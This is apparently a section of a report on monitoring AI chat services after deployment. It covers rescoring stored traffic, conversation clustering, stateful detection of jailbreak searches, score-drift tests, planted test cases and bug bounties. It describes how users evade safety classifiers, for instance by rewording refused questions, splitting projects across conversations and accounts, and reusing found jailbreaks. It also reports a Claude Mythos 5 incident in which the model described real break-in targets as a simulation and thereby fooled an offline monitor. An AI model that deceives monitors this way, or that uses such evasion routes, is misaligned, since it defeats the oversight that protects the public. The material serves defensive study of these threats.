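Whenever operators update the live classifier, they can run the new version on stored traffic and compare the results with the old ones. The exchanges to examine first are those that the old version let through but the new version flags.

Most of the newly flagged exchanges will probably be harmless. Suppose the new version raises 4,600 false alarms a day, as the old one did, but half of them are on exchanges the old version passed. Suppose it also catches 30 of the 100 harmful exchanges that the old version missed each day. Over 30 days of stored traffic, it would flag 69,900 exchanges that the old version had passed, and only 900 of them (1.3%) would be harmful. The stronger offline monitor should therefore check the new flags before people review them.

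Retraining can create false alarms. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, its false positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought the new classifier was probably blocking more general biology. On stored traffic, a change like that would flag a new batch of biology conversations, which could be mistaken for a wave of evasion.

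A newly flagged exchange shows only that the new version scored it above the threshold. If reviewers confirm that the answer gave prohibited help, the operator has found a miss and knows when it happened. The miss doesn't establish that the user was evading the classifier, because the old version may have been bad at the subject. The rules may also have changed since the exchange, so reviewers should apply the rules in force at the time to decide whether the old version failed, and the current rules to decide whether the new version works.

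The operator can also check whether the new version still flags old exchanges that reviewers confirmed as harmful. Tehabsim and colleagues found that teaching a detector one attack weakened it against others, which is a good reason to run this check before the update goes live.

Rescoring is harder for a probe, because it reads the language model's activations rather than text. A model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each produces about 188,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 600-token answer would take up about 226 megabytes, and a day of such answers on the invented service would take up about 2.3 petabytes. The operator would instead have to keep the text and rerun the same version of the language model over it, which takes far more compute than running the probe.

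Rescoring can find missed cases only in text the operator still stores. If an operator updates the classifier every 60 days but deletes text after 30, the new version can examine only the second half of the traffic since the last update. The operator could cover all the traffic by rescoring at least every 30 days with whatever experimental version is available, even if it isn't ready to block anything. Once reviewers confirm a case, the operator can search back through stored traffic for other uses of the same method.

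### Grouping conversations to find unfamiliar misuse

A monitor that detects known kinds of harm may miss a new kind. An operator can look for unfamiliar misuse by using software to group conversations and then reading descriptions of the groups.

Anthropic introduced a tool of this type, called Clio, in December 2024. A language model first describes each conversation in a few words, such as its topic and the user's task, and leaves out private details. Clio converts these descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones. A language model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start with a broad subject such as programming and move to narrower ones. Clio hides groups with too few users, because a very small group could identify someone.

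Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. This is good evidence that analysts can trust Clio's overall picture of what people discuss, but the test didn't measure how often Clio would reveal a conversation that someone had disguised.

Anthropic's analysts also used Clio on real traffic. They found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked unremarkable on its own. They then compared Clio's groups with the flags from the company's classifiers and found that the classifiers sometimes missed harmful content when users asked for a translation. The second finding is closer to what an operator wants from a search because it identifies a type of conversation that the classifiers handle badly.

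Clio is much less suited to rare misuse. A random million exchanges from the invented service would contain about ten misses, probably on different subjects. Clio would scatter them among larger groups of harmless conversations, and even if it grouped them together, the group might be too small to display. The operator could instead run Clio only on the exchanges that the offline monitor flagged as suspicious, where misses are much more common. A tight group of strange requests would then be easier to see, but the operator would have to lower the minimum group size and lose some of the privacy it provides.

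In February 2025, Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for models that can operate a computer. A language model summarises each interaction separately, then summarises those summaries to describe the overall pattern of use. Clicking one advertisement is harmless, for example, but thousands of clicks may be part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. A reviewer can read the overview first and open the full records only if something looks wrong.

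Summaries lose detail, however, and some errors carry over from one level to the next. If the first summary describes a disguised request by its cover story, the second can't correct the mistake. The operator should keep a link from every summary to the original text and have reviewers check some originals whose summaries look harmless.

Operators can test the settings of such tools on public conversations before using private ones. When outside research partners used Anthropic Insights, a tool for analysing conversation data, they ran their configurations on the public WildChat dataset and checked the results before the tool processed any conversations from Claude users.

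### Blind spots that both monitors share

A company may train its live classifier and its offline monitor on the same examples, or build both from the same family of language models. The offline monitor's extra time then helps with exchanges that the live classifier misjudged because it had too little time, but much less with disguises that neither has learned to recognise.

Searching stored traffic can make evasion look like a smaller share of the misses than it is. Suppose a classifier misses 100 cases in a day, of which 70 are ordinary errors and 30 are evasions. An offline monitor that reads everything might find 63 of the errors but only 6 of the evasions. Evasions would then make up 9% of the cases found, although they are 30% of all misses. A manager who read only the search results might decide that evasion was a minor problem and spend the budget on better coverage of neglected subjects.

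The hardest answers to catch are themselves disguised, so they look harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the words stand for. Judging the response then helps little. The operator can add a monitor from another developer, or have a model restate the answer in plain language before scoring it. Neither is certain to work, and Leong's tests gave no clear sign that a very different second classifier does better than a similar one. Reviewing a small random sample is still useful, although the reviewers may be fooled too.

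Giving a monitor more to read can also backfire. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the break-ins, its new offline monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. These monitors read the notes that a model writes while it works, where the model had repeatedly claimed that the targets were part of a simulation. The monitors accepted this claim and concluded that nobody was being harmed. The company's new live monitors did reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents.

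Another Anthropic experiment suggests a remedy. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps from the incident, without the story leading up to them. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. An operator could similarly have the monitor score an answer twice, once with the full conversation and once without the user's explanations, and send the answer to a reviewer if the scores differ widely. The operator would still need the first score, because a harmful project split into innocent-looking questions is visible only in the full conversation.

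### The 30-day rule and its cost

All these searches require stored text, but some customers pay for a service on the understanding that none will be kept. Anthropic ended that arrangement for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with its 30-day rule, which it introduced to look for misuse across many requests. The company had prepared for the change. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it completed an internal report in April 2026 on how different storage rules could improve its safeguards.

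Thirty days is short compared with the projects that worry Anthropic most. The company expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a weapon of mass destruction. If such a project lasted 90 days, the archive would hold at most a third of that period at any time, unless something in the traffic led Anthropic to open an investigation and keep the data longer.

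The rule's privacy protections also limit the search. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, employees can open an unflagged conversation only if the customer asks in writing. Reviewers therefore can't read a random sample of these customers' unflagged traffic to look for evasions that both the live classifier and the offline monitor missed.

Some customers had to change settings or, on Microsoft's cloud, open a separate subscription to use the new models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many companies, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention at all. Letting another company hold their data could require them to notify all their own customers and update contracts. Some must also follow rules about who may see confidential legal material or drug safety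 reports, so review by Anthropic's staff is a problem even if the storage is secure.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* defends the rule as a way to research and mitigate jailbreaks, but acknowledges that it "carries real costs for us with customers". Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an alternative that OpenAI was testing in August. That system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, while the company keeps its promise to retain no data.

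In September, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to hold the stored text themselves. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days of storage as the default, but lets eligible customers use the Fable models without storage for their internal business applications until the new system is ready. During this period, the live classifiers still run on that traffic, but an offline monitor has no stored text to search.

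An early version of the new system was due on November 23, 2026. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* explains that the text remains in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days, and the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans it from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If the software finds something, the customer gets an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the text. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage, and Anthropic expects the cost to be negligible.

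This arrangement solves much of the privacy problem and keeps automated searching possible. It should work well against a thief who uses a company's stolen password, because the company's security team can quickly find out whether an employee sent the requests. It is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer decides how to respond to the alert. Unless the customer shares the conversation, Anthropic also can't check whether an alert was correct or learn how an unfamiliar evasion worked, which were among its reasons for wanting the archive.

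## Finding patterns across exchanges and accounts

The searches in the previous section mostly judge one exchange or conversation at a time. Stateful detection uses a history of many exchanges, so it can also find evidence that appears only when they are compared, such as sixty rewordings of one refused question in an afternoon.

### Counting near neighbours

The simplest version turns each new query into an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings end up close together. It then counts how many of the account's recent queries are within a set distance of the new one, and raises an alert if there are too many.

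Suppose the system raises an alert when a query has 20 near neighbours among the account's last 1,000. Queries about unrelated topics, such as soup, taxes and football, stay far below that threshold. But a user who keeps rewording one chemistry question triggers the alert on the twenty-first version, even if the classifier flagged none of them. Reviewers can then start with the last version, which is the most likely to be a harmful exchange the classifier missed, because people usually stop searching when they have found what they wanted.

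The method comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker who can only submit pictures and read the labels returned may need to try thousands of slight variations to find one the classifier gets wrong. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this search instead of judging each picture individually. They trained a neural network to give similar encodings to a picture and to rotated, shifted or brightened copies of it. For each new query, their system computes the average distance between its encoding and those of the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account, and flags the query if the average is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system would flag 0.1% of the pictures in a standard training set if they arrived in random order.

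Chen and colleagues then ran two known attacks against the system. One needed about 14,700 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed about 325,000 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence relies on closing the account at each detection, so an attacker would have to open hundreds or thousands of accounts to finish. If each account cost $5, the shorter attack would cost about $1,440.

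In both tests, the system raised about one detection for every 51 queries. This is the fastest rate possible, because the system needs 50 earlier queries to compare against and clears its history after each detection. When Chen and colleagues varied the longer attack to make its queries look less alike, the attack still triggered at least 100 detections on average. They also suggest waiting a random number of queries before banning the account, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the detection.

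*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, also called Blacklight, that compares queries from all accounts. It rounds a picture's pixel values and applies a hash function to every run of 20 or 50 consecutive values. The function turns each run into a code that is practically impossible to reverse, and Blacklight keeps 50 of these as the picture's fingerprint. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier picture, Blacklight flags the query. Looking up codes in an index is much faster than comparing pictures directly. In the researchers' test, comparing one picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes. The fingerprints need about 2 gigabytes per million queries, or 20 gigabytes a day at the volume of the invented service.

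Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image-recognition tasks, and it detected every attack. It needed seven queries or fewer on average to detect four of the attacks, and between 19 and 48 to detect the fifth. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of harmless pictures. When Blacklight refused every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

The same paper reports that the method of Chen and colleagues detected less than 2% of an attack's queries. This figure understates the older method's strength, since one detection in 51 queries is 1.96%. But it does mean the method depends on bans. Li and colleagues found that 78% to 100% of attacks succeeded when attackers continued after each detection.

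Neither false-alarm rate would necessarily hold on a large service. Li and colleagues measured theirs on test sets of at most 50,000 pictures. A system that compares each query with 10,000,000 others has far more chances of an accidental match, and thousands of people may upload the same popular picture. Feng and colleagues studied stateful defences further and concluded in 2023 that they were not yet secure against attacks of this kind.

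### From pictures to conversations

Text is harder to compare than images. An attacker who wants an altered picture to look like the original can change it only slightly, so the attempts resemble each other. Two jailbreak attempts may share no wording. Harmless users also often send similar text, as when someone asks for another version of a cover letter, and a company's program may send the same 500-word instruction with every request. If a neighbour count wrongly flagged 0.1% of exchanges, the invented service, which handles 10 million exchanges a day, would get 10,000 false alerts daily.

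*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused, and for sudden changes in a session's topic. The invented service flags 5,000 exchanges a day, so it would compare new queries with the 150,000 exchanges flagged in the last 30 days instead of all 300,000,000. An unflagged exchange that closely resembles ten flagged ones is a strong candidate for a successful evasion. To avoid alerts about repeated instructions, the operator can compare only the part of each request that changes.

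Some users never repeat themselves but move towards a harmful request in small steps. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for this pattern within a single conversation. A small language model turns each user message into an embedding. A recurrent network keeps a memory, stored as a fixed-size list of numbers, and updates it with every message. A final classifier uses both the memory and the latest message, so it can react to a gradual change as well as to one openly harmful request. The system takes about 19 milliseconds per message and doesn't have to process the earlier conversation again.

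Albrethsen and colleagues, who all work for the company Highflame, tested their detector on 210 jailbreak conversations and 800 harmless ones. It had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, and it detected a jailbreak after 4.2 messages on average. The best recall among nine other filters was 61%. Four of those filters were large language models, most of them specialised for safety screening. Three did better when given only the last five messages than when given the whole conversation, and the fourth did equally well with either. Long harmless stretches apparently interfered with detection, so an operator can't assume that a monitor with more history will perform better.

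These results imply about 28 false alarms among the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%. At that rate, if the invented service's exchanges formed 2,000,000 conversations a day, the detector would raise about 70,000 false alarms a day. The test may also have been easier than live traffic. The harmless and harmful conversations came mostly from different collections, and the jailbreaks had a median of seven turns, compared with four for the harmless conversations. A detector could learn such differences without learning to recognise intent. Three of the collections also supplied training examples, though not the same conversations. The detector reads only the user's messages, so it can't tell whether the model refused.

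### Following one user across conversations

A user can start a new conversation for every question, which resets a detector like DeepContext. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studies users who split a harmful project into questions that look harmless on their own. The paper mentions the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. His earlier questions to ChatGPT included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona.

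One defence is to give a classifier each user's most recent questions. Brown and colleagues found that this worked when about half of those questions were harmful, but failed when the user mixed in many harmless ones, because these pushed out the earlier harmful questions. Their system therefore keeps each user's most suspicious questions, up to 30, instead of the most recent. One classifier scores how suspicious each question is, and a second model reads the stored questions together whenever the user sends a new one. If the second model judges the user harmful, the system refuses further requests.

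To test this, the researchers simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier questions. The harmful users sent fragments of biology questions that safety-trained models refuse, and the harmless users sent fragments of biology questions that the same models answer. For Llama 3 70B, a large open model, reading the stored questions together raised the ROC-AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. For a smaller model the researchers had trained for the task, the ROC-AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

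This test was harder than live traffic because even the harmless users asked about hazardous biology, but easier because the classifier that chose the questions had trained on fragments produced by the same method. The improvement is real but far from enough for automatic bans. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.86 can still have very low recall at the thresholds an operator could use in practice, as Tehabsim and colleagues found with one that scored 0.962. Brown and colleagues also found that harmless filler still raised the false-alarm rate of every classifier they tried.

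The filler works because a heavy user has more chances to look suspicious. Suppose 1% of harmless questions score high enough to be stored. A user who asks 10 questions will have none of these about 90% of the time, but a user who asks 3,000 will have about 30, enough to fill the store. The second model then has to distinguish a busy biology teacher from someone planning harm, using only each user's most suspicious questions. The operator could also store some ordinary questions, or tell the model how many questions the user has sent.

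### Links between accounts

All these methods lose track of a user who changes accounts. If someone makes 60 attempts from 60 accounts, one from each, counting similar attempts within each account finds none. Chen and colleagues assume that opening an account costs something, and Brown and colleagues assume that the operator can trace every question to one user. Both assumptions are more plausible for a service that requires payment or proof of identity than for a free one.

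An operator can instead compare content across accounts, as Blacklight does. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. When a request arrives, the monitor retrieves related information from other users and conversations and decides whether the request belongs to a larger harmful project. With simulated users, it identified misuse up to 31% sooner than well-tuned monitors that saw one conversation at a time, and it added little delay for most users. Real attackers may work harder than simulated ones to make their accounts look unrelated.

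Accounts may also share a payment card, phone number, network address or active hours. Some of these details are stronger evidence than others. Two accounts with the same card probably belong to one person or household, while two with the same network address may belong to strangers at the same university.

Merging all linked accounts can group unrelated people. Suppose account A shares a card with account B, and B shares a network address with 5,000 customers of a mobile phone company. The merge would treat more than 5,000 people as one user, whose combined activity would look suspicious. The operator could ignore any address that more than 20 accounts share, but this would also discard the link between an attacker's accounts if more than 20 of them used the same address. A better rule gives each link less weight the more accounts share the detail, and merges two accounts only if the combined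 weight of the links between them is high.

If the operator bans every account in a linked group, a mistaken link gets an innocent user banned for a stranger's requests. Li and colleagues preferred to refuse individual queries partly because a false alarm then has little effect on a harmless user. An operator could use a weak link only to decide which conversations reviewers read first, and require stronger evidence before closing an account.

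### The search for an evasion and its later use

Counting similar queries works best while someone is still developing an evasion. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack needed 660,000 queries against one company's classifiers and 800,000 against another's. The accounts used were exempt from bans. The paper recommends monitoring across traffic.

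People who copy a working evasion don't leave a long series of attempts. Suppose one person makes 2,000 attempts to find a method and 300 others then use it once each. A detector that counts similar queries within each account could easily find the first person but none of the other 300. Comparing queries across accounts might reveal some of the copies if they share a long passage. However, people also share harmless prompts, and each user will adapt the text to a different question.

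The search may also take place where the operator can't see it. Chen and colleagues point out that their defence by definition can't detect an attack that someone prepares without querying the operator's system, for example by practising on a model they run themselves.

When the search happens on the operator's own service, the operator needs to detect it quickly. If the system raises an alert at the twenty-first of 2,000 attempts and the operator suspends the account within minutes, the person may never finish the search. A weekly batch job would produce the same alert after the method had spread. The operator could run the comparison immediately, since it takes little compute, and leave slower work for later, such as having a large model read a user's whole history.

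### Monitoring the distribution of scores

An operator can also monitor the distribution of the classifier's scores across all traffic, without separating it by user. The usual tool is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, which compares two sets of scores. For every possible score, the operator calculates the share of each set at or below it, and the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 90% of last month's scores were at or below 0.1, compared with 85% of today's, and no other score gives a larger difference, the statistic is 0.05.

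Leong tested this with a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first scores in the stream. He built 800 test streams from four classifiers and five types of change, such as paraphrased requests or published jailbreaks. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of the new type. For 694 streams (86.8%), the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change.

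The monitor never missed the change in any of the 800 streams. All 106 failures involved false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. But the changes were artificial and extreme, since the traffic went from entirely harmless to mostly harmful at a single point. With the smaller window, the alarm came on average about 40 prompts after the change, when new prompts made up about 40% of the window.

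The monitor also responds to differences unrelated to harm. For one type of change, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but his program cut every text after 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts contained only harmless text. The monitor raised alarms on these streams too.

Variety in harmless traffic causes false alarms for the same reason. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including programming, creative writing and longer conversations, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. In the main test, between 2% and 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams triggered an alarm, depending on the classifier. At those rates, if the invented service divided its traffic into 20,000 such streams a day, it would get 400 to 1,900 false alarms daily.

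A larger sample makes smaller changes detectable, but missed exchanges are so rare that even an enormous sample may not be enough. On the invented day, 100 of 10,000,000 exchanges are misses. Even if all 100 scored higher than every harmless exchange, they would change the share of exchanges at or below any given score by at most 0.00001.

If the operator knows the normal distribution exactly, a KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of exchanges. Setting this equal to 0.00001 gives √n = 136,000, so n is about 18.5 billion, which the service would need about 1,850 days, or five years, to collect. On the worse day, with 1,600 misses, the largest possible change is 0.00016, so the test would need about 72 million exchanges, or a week of traffic.

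Neither test would work in practice, because ordinary traffic changes by more than this. If chemistry homework rose from 1% to 1.1% of requests at the start of a school term, it could shift the distribution by as much as 0.001, a hundred times the effect of the 100 misses.

Other statistics can detect smaller changes than Leong's monitor, which reliably detected new prompts only when they made up about 20% of traffic. One of them, CUSUM, adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold. In a simulation, it took about 930 exchanges to detect a 4% share, which would still mean 400,000 misses a day on the invented service. Its false-alarm rate is also unclear, because two runs of the same experiment on mixed traffic gave 100% and 6.6%, and Leong could not explain the difference.

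Successful evasions are especially hard to find this way because they produce low scores, as harmless requests do. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had evaded one classifier through that classifier's monitor, which missed the change in 38 of 40 streams. Most of the same prompts had raised a second classifier's scores, and that classifier's monitor detected the change in 14 of 40 streams.

Score monitoring is much better at finding faults. If an update to the language model changed the score distribution by 0.05, a KS test could detect the change after about 740 exchanges, which is a few seconds of traffic on the invented service. The operator can also apply the test to single accounts. Someone searching for an evasion may send dozens of requests that score just below the threshold. These could easily make up 20% of that account's recent traffic, even though they are invisible in the total.

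### Two cases at Anthropic

Anthropic has described campaigns that became clear only when it combined evidence from many exchanges. In November 2025, it reported on an espionage group that it calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations, and succeeded in a few cases. The group presented the work as defensive security testing and divided it into smaller technical tasks.

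Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. At the peak, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second, faster than any human could have made them by hand. Counting requests per account would detect that pace, but it would also flag many legitimate programming jobs, so the pace alone could not have established what the group was doing. Anthropic did not disclose which signal it noticed first or how long the group had been active by then, so outsiders cannot tell whether its monitoring detected the activity quickly or only after missing it for weeks.

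The second case involves distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could send in a month.

According to Anthropic, the evidence included shared payment methods, coordinated timing and many similar requests aimed at the same abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. The 16 million exchanges are only those Anthropic found and attributed. It did not publish its detectors' error rates, so the number it missed is unknown.

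Statistical tests are better suited to detecting this kind of activity than to finding a few harmful answers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares the embeddings of a window of recent queries with those of trusted past traffic. Its statistic, maximum mean discrepancy, is large when queries resemble others in their own set more than those in the other set. The operator sets the threshold using only harmless past traffic, so no examples of attacks are needed. The paper reports that the detector worked across fourteen combinations of attack and normal queries, both for single users and for traffic that mixed many users' queries.

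The method works when the queries together change the overall mix, even if no single query looks unusual. A company that wants to copy a model's abilities needs a great many answers, so it will find it hard to avoid changing the mix. Someone who already has a working evasion and wants one prohibited answer can get it with a single query, which has almost no effect on the mix.

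## Testing the monitoring with known evasions and outside reports

Even with offline monitors, account histories and a team of reviewers, an operator doesn't know how often its monitoring would detect a successful evasion. It can find out by testing the monitoring on known cases. In a seeded test, staff deliberately put harmful or evasive exchanges into the system and count how many the monitoring finds. Reports from outsiders who have broken the classifier provide more known cases.

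### Planting known cases

The best test material is a recorded exchange that once got past the live classifier, for example during earlier red-teaming. Staff can insert it among the stored exchanges, so the model doesn't have to write anything harmful for the test. Because the live classifier has already missed this exchange, the test measures what the later layers add.

Staff can test dangerous material without touching customers' data by using an isolated copy of the system with its own storage and review queue, but the copy may lack the live system's faults. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that infrastructure bugs could defeat safeguards as effectively as a jailbreak, and recommend testing the whole system end to end. A clean copy would probably not have included the setting that switched off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on its contractors' platforms for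 eleven months. Sending one test request a week through those platforms, worded so plainly that any working classifier would flag it, could have exposed the fault within days.

Staff can also send the cases through the live service from test accounts. The operator keeps the list of these accounts where neither the monitor nor the reviewers can read it. The accounts have to look ordinary. If staff opened 200 of them in one afternoon and used them only for testing, reviewers would soon recognise them, and a stateful detector would have no history to examine. Whoever holds the list must stop any ban or police report that a test case triggers, and later remove the test cases from the statistics. If 200 test cases were left in, they would triple the apparent number of daily misses on the invented service, which has 100 real ones.

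Suppose staff plant 200 cases over a month and the monitoring finds 150. The operator can trace the other 50 through the layers to see where each one was missed.

| Layer | Cases that reached it | Cases it kept | Cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the text | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Offline monitor | 190 | 162 | 28 |
| Ranking for review | 162 | 155 | 7 |
| Human reviewers | 155 | 150 | 5 |

The reviewers confirmed 97% of the cases they read, so training them further could add at most five more confirmed cases. A perfect offline monitor would raise the total to about 176 if the later layers performed as before. The ten cases that never reached storage suggest a fault that improving the monitor would not fix.

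The monitoring found 75% of the 200 planted cases, but in a sample of that size the figure partly reflects chance. The 95% Wilson interval for the true detection rate runs from 68.6% to 80.5%. It contains every rate p for which the observed 75% is within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/200).

This calculation treats the cases as independent, but staff might have written ten variations on each of 20 methods. If the monitoring detected every variation of 15 methods and none of the other five, the test would contain only 20 independent results, and the interval would run from 53% to 89%.

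### Evasions unlike the planted ones

Staff can plant only methods they know about, and the monitor's developers have probably trained it on many of the same methods. Suppose 40% of real evasions resemble the planted cases, and the monitoring detects 75% of those but only 10% of the rest. It would detect 36% of all evasions, far below the bottom of the interval estimated from the planted cases. Planting 20,000 cases from the same collection would greatly narrow that interval but not move it closer to 36%.

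Test results for live classifiers depend heavily on the collection of attacks used. In May 2025, Anthropic applied known jailbreak methods to 25 harmful biology questions, which produced about 10,000 test cases, and its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of the attacks that outside testers had used successfully against an early version. Outside and internal testers still found several methods that extracted prohibited information, although most of the answers were much worse than an unprotected model's. The 10,000 cases were also less varied than one would expect from so large a set, since they all came from the same 25 questions.

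An operator can measure part of this weakness by withholding some families of evasion methods from the monitor's developers, then planting cases that use them. If the monitor finds 75% of the familiar cases but 30% of the withheld ones, the lower figure is the better estimate of how well it will detect the next new method. Even that estimate may be too high, because someone at the company knew the withheld methods, and an outsider may invent one less similar to those the developers have seen.

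### Threat image projection in airports

Airports have planted test cases in routine work for more than twenty years. With threat image projection, the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat gets a message that it was artificial, and one who doesn't react in time gets a message that they missed it. The airport learns how often its screeners detect threats that almost never appear in real bags.

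In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) studied when these records fairly measure one person's work. They recommend combining data over a long enough period and using a large library of pictures that represent the real threats. Threats are harder to spot in some pictures because of the angle of the object or the clutter around it. If a company ranked its reviewers on five planted exchanges each, the rankings would mostly reflect how difficult each reviewer's exchanges were.

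Planting threats also changes how people search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In 2013, Wolfe and other colleagues reported a similar effect in 125 newly trained US airport screeners. The screeners also did better on rare threats just after a session with threats in half the bags and feedback on every answer.

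Reviewers of chatbot traffic may well have the same difficulty, since someone who reads random unflagged exchanges could go months without finding a miss. A few planted cases a day would probably keep reviewers more alert. But the operator would then be measuring the detection rate of reviewers who regularly see planted cases, and that rate could fall if the operator stopped planting them.

Artificial cases have to be convincing too. If the inserted pictures have odd edges, screeners can learn to recognise the insertion instead of the weapon. Reviewers could similarly learn to spot planted exchanges if they are all short or all come from one old red-teaming project.

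Threat image projection tests only how well people read X-ray images. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. For an AI company, inserting old text into the archive is like projecting a threat image, and sending requests through a live test account is closer to an undercover visit. Using a live account costs more, but it tests how requests get into the archive as well as the people who read them.

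### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. In May 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past its live classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the maximum in later campaigns was $35,000, and testers received a bonus for each especially detailed answer.

Every successful submission gives the operator an exchange that the live classifier is known to have missed. The tester documents the method, a grader confirms that the answer was harmful, and the log records that the system let it through. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on the bounty systems to continuously assess how well they identify users who get past the defences, but it did not publish a detection rate.

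The result of such a test depends heavily on whether the operator counts the testers identified or the successful evasions detected. Testers sent about 53,000 queries for every serious weakness they found in Anthropic's older pair of classifiers. A monitor could easily identify a tester from thousands of failed attempts and still miss the one that worked.

The operator can therefore run the test twice, first with each tester's full history and then with only the successful exchange, sent from a new account. Suppose the monitoring identifies 18 of 20 successful testers from their histories but only 7 of the 20 successful exchanges on their own. The first figure measures how well it finds people developing an evasion, and the second how well it finds people reusing one.

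Bounty cases also overrepresent some kinds of evasion. Testers have permission, so they have no reason to spread their attempts over many accounts. Anthropic's later campaigns paid more for universal attacks than for those that got answers to only some of the questions, so testers had little reason to submit narrow ones. A monitor that detects most of the submissions may still miss an evasion that works for a single question.

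### What discovery rates measure

Cunningham and colleagues counted serious weaknesses (attacks that worked on more than five of the eight questions) in all four of their systems. The intervals in the last column are not from the paper, and they assume that the discoveries are independent random events.

| System | Testers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
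| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The rates fall from the first system to the last, but the intervals overlap. If the older pair and the final cascade were equally hard to break, at most one of their 14 combined discoveries would be in the final cascade about 15% of the time by chance.

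When it tested the two cascades, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions from the earlier tests, raised the top reward and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. Most of these changes probably helped the testers, so the cascades may be stronger than they look in the raw comparison.

The time testers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to evade. Against the older pair of classifiers, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model, and they reported an average of 27 hours to find one. They found only one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours.

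No bounty participant found a jailbreak that fully broke the two-stage cascade. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. When nobody fully succeeds in a bounty, the result therefore shows what its participants could do under its rules, and better-equipped people may do more. The same caution applies to the final cascade, which nobody fully broke in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

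A discovery rate counts new methods per attempt by people who are trying to find one, so it also can't be converted into a rate of undetected use. Multiplying the final cascade's rate by the invented service's 10,000,000 daily exchanges would predict 50 new serious evasions a day, which is far too many because hardly any ordinary users are looking for one. The calculation can also underestimate use, because one person who finds a method may use it a thousand times or pass it to a thousand others. A low rate suggests that few people will succeed, but it doesn't rule out that someone has already been using a working method for a month.

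### Forums, markets and leaked keys

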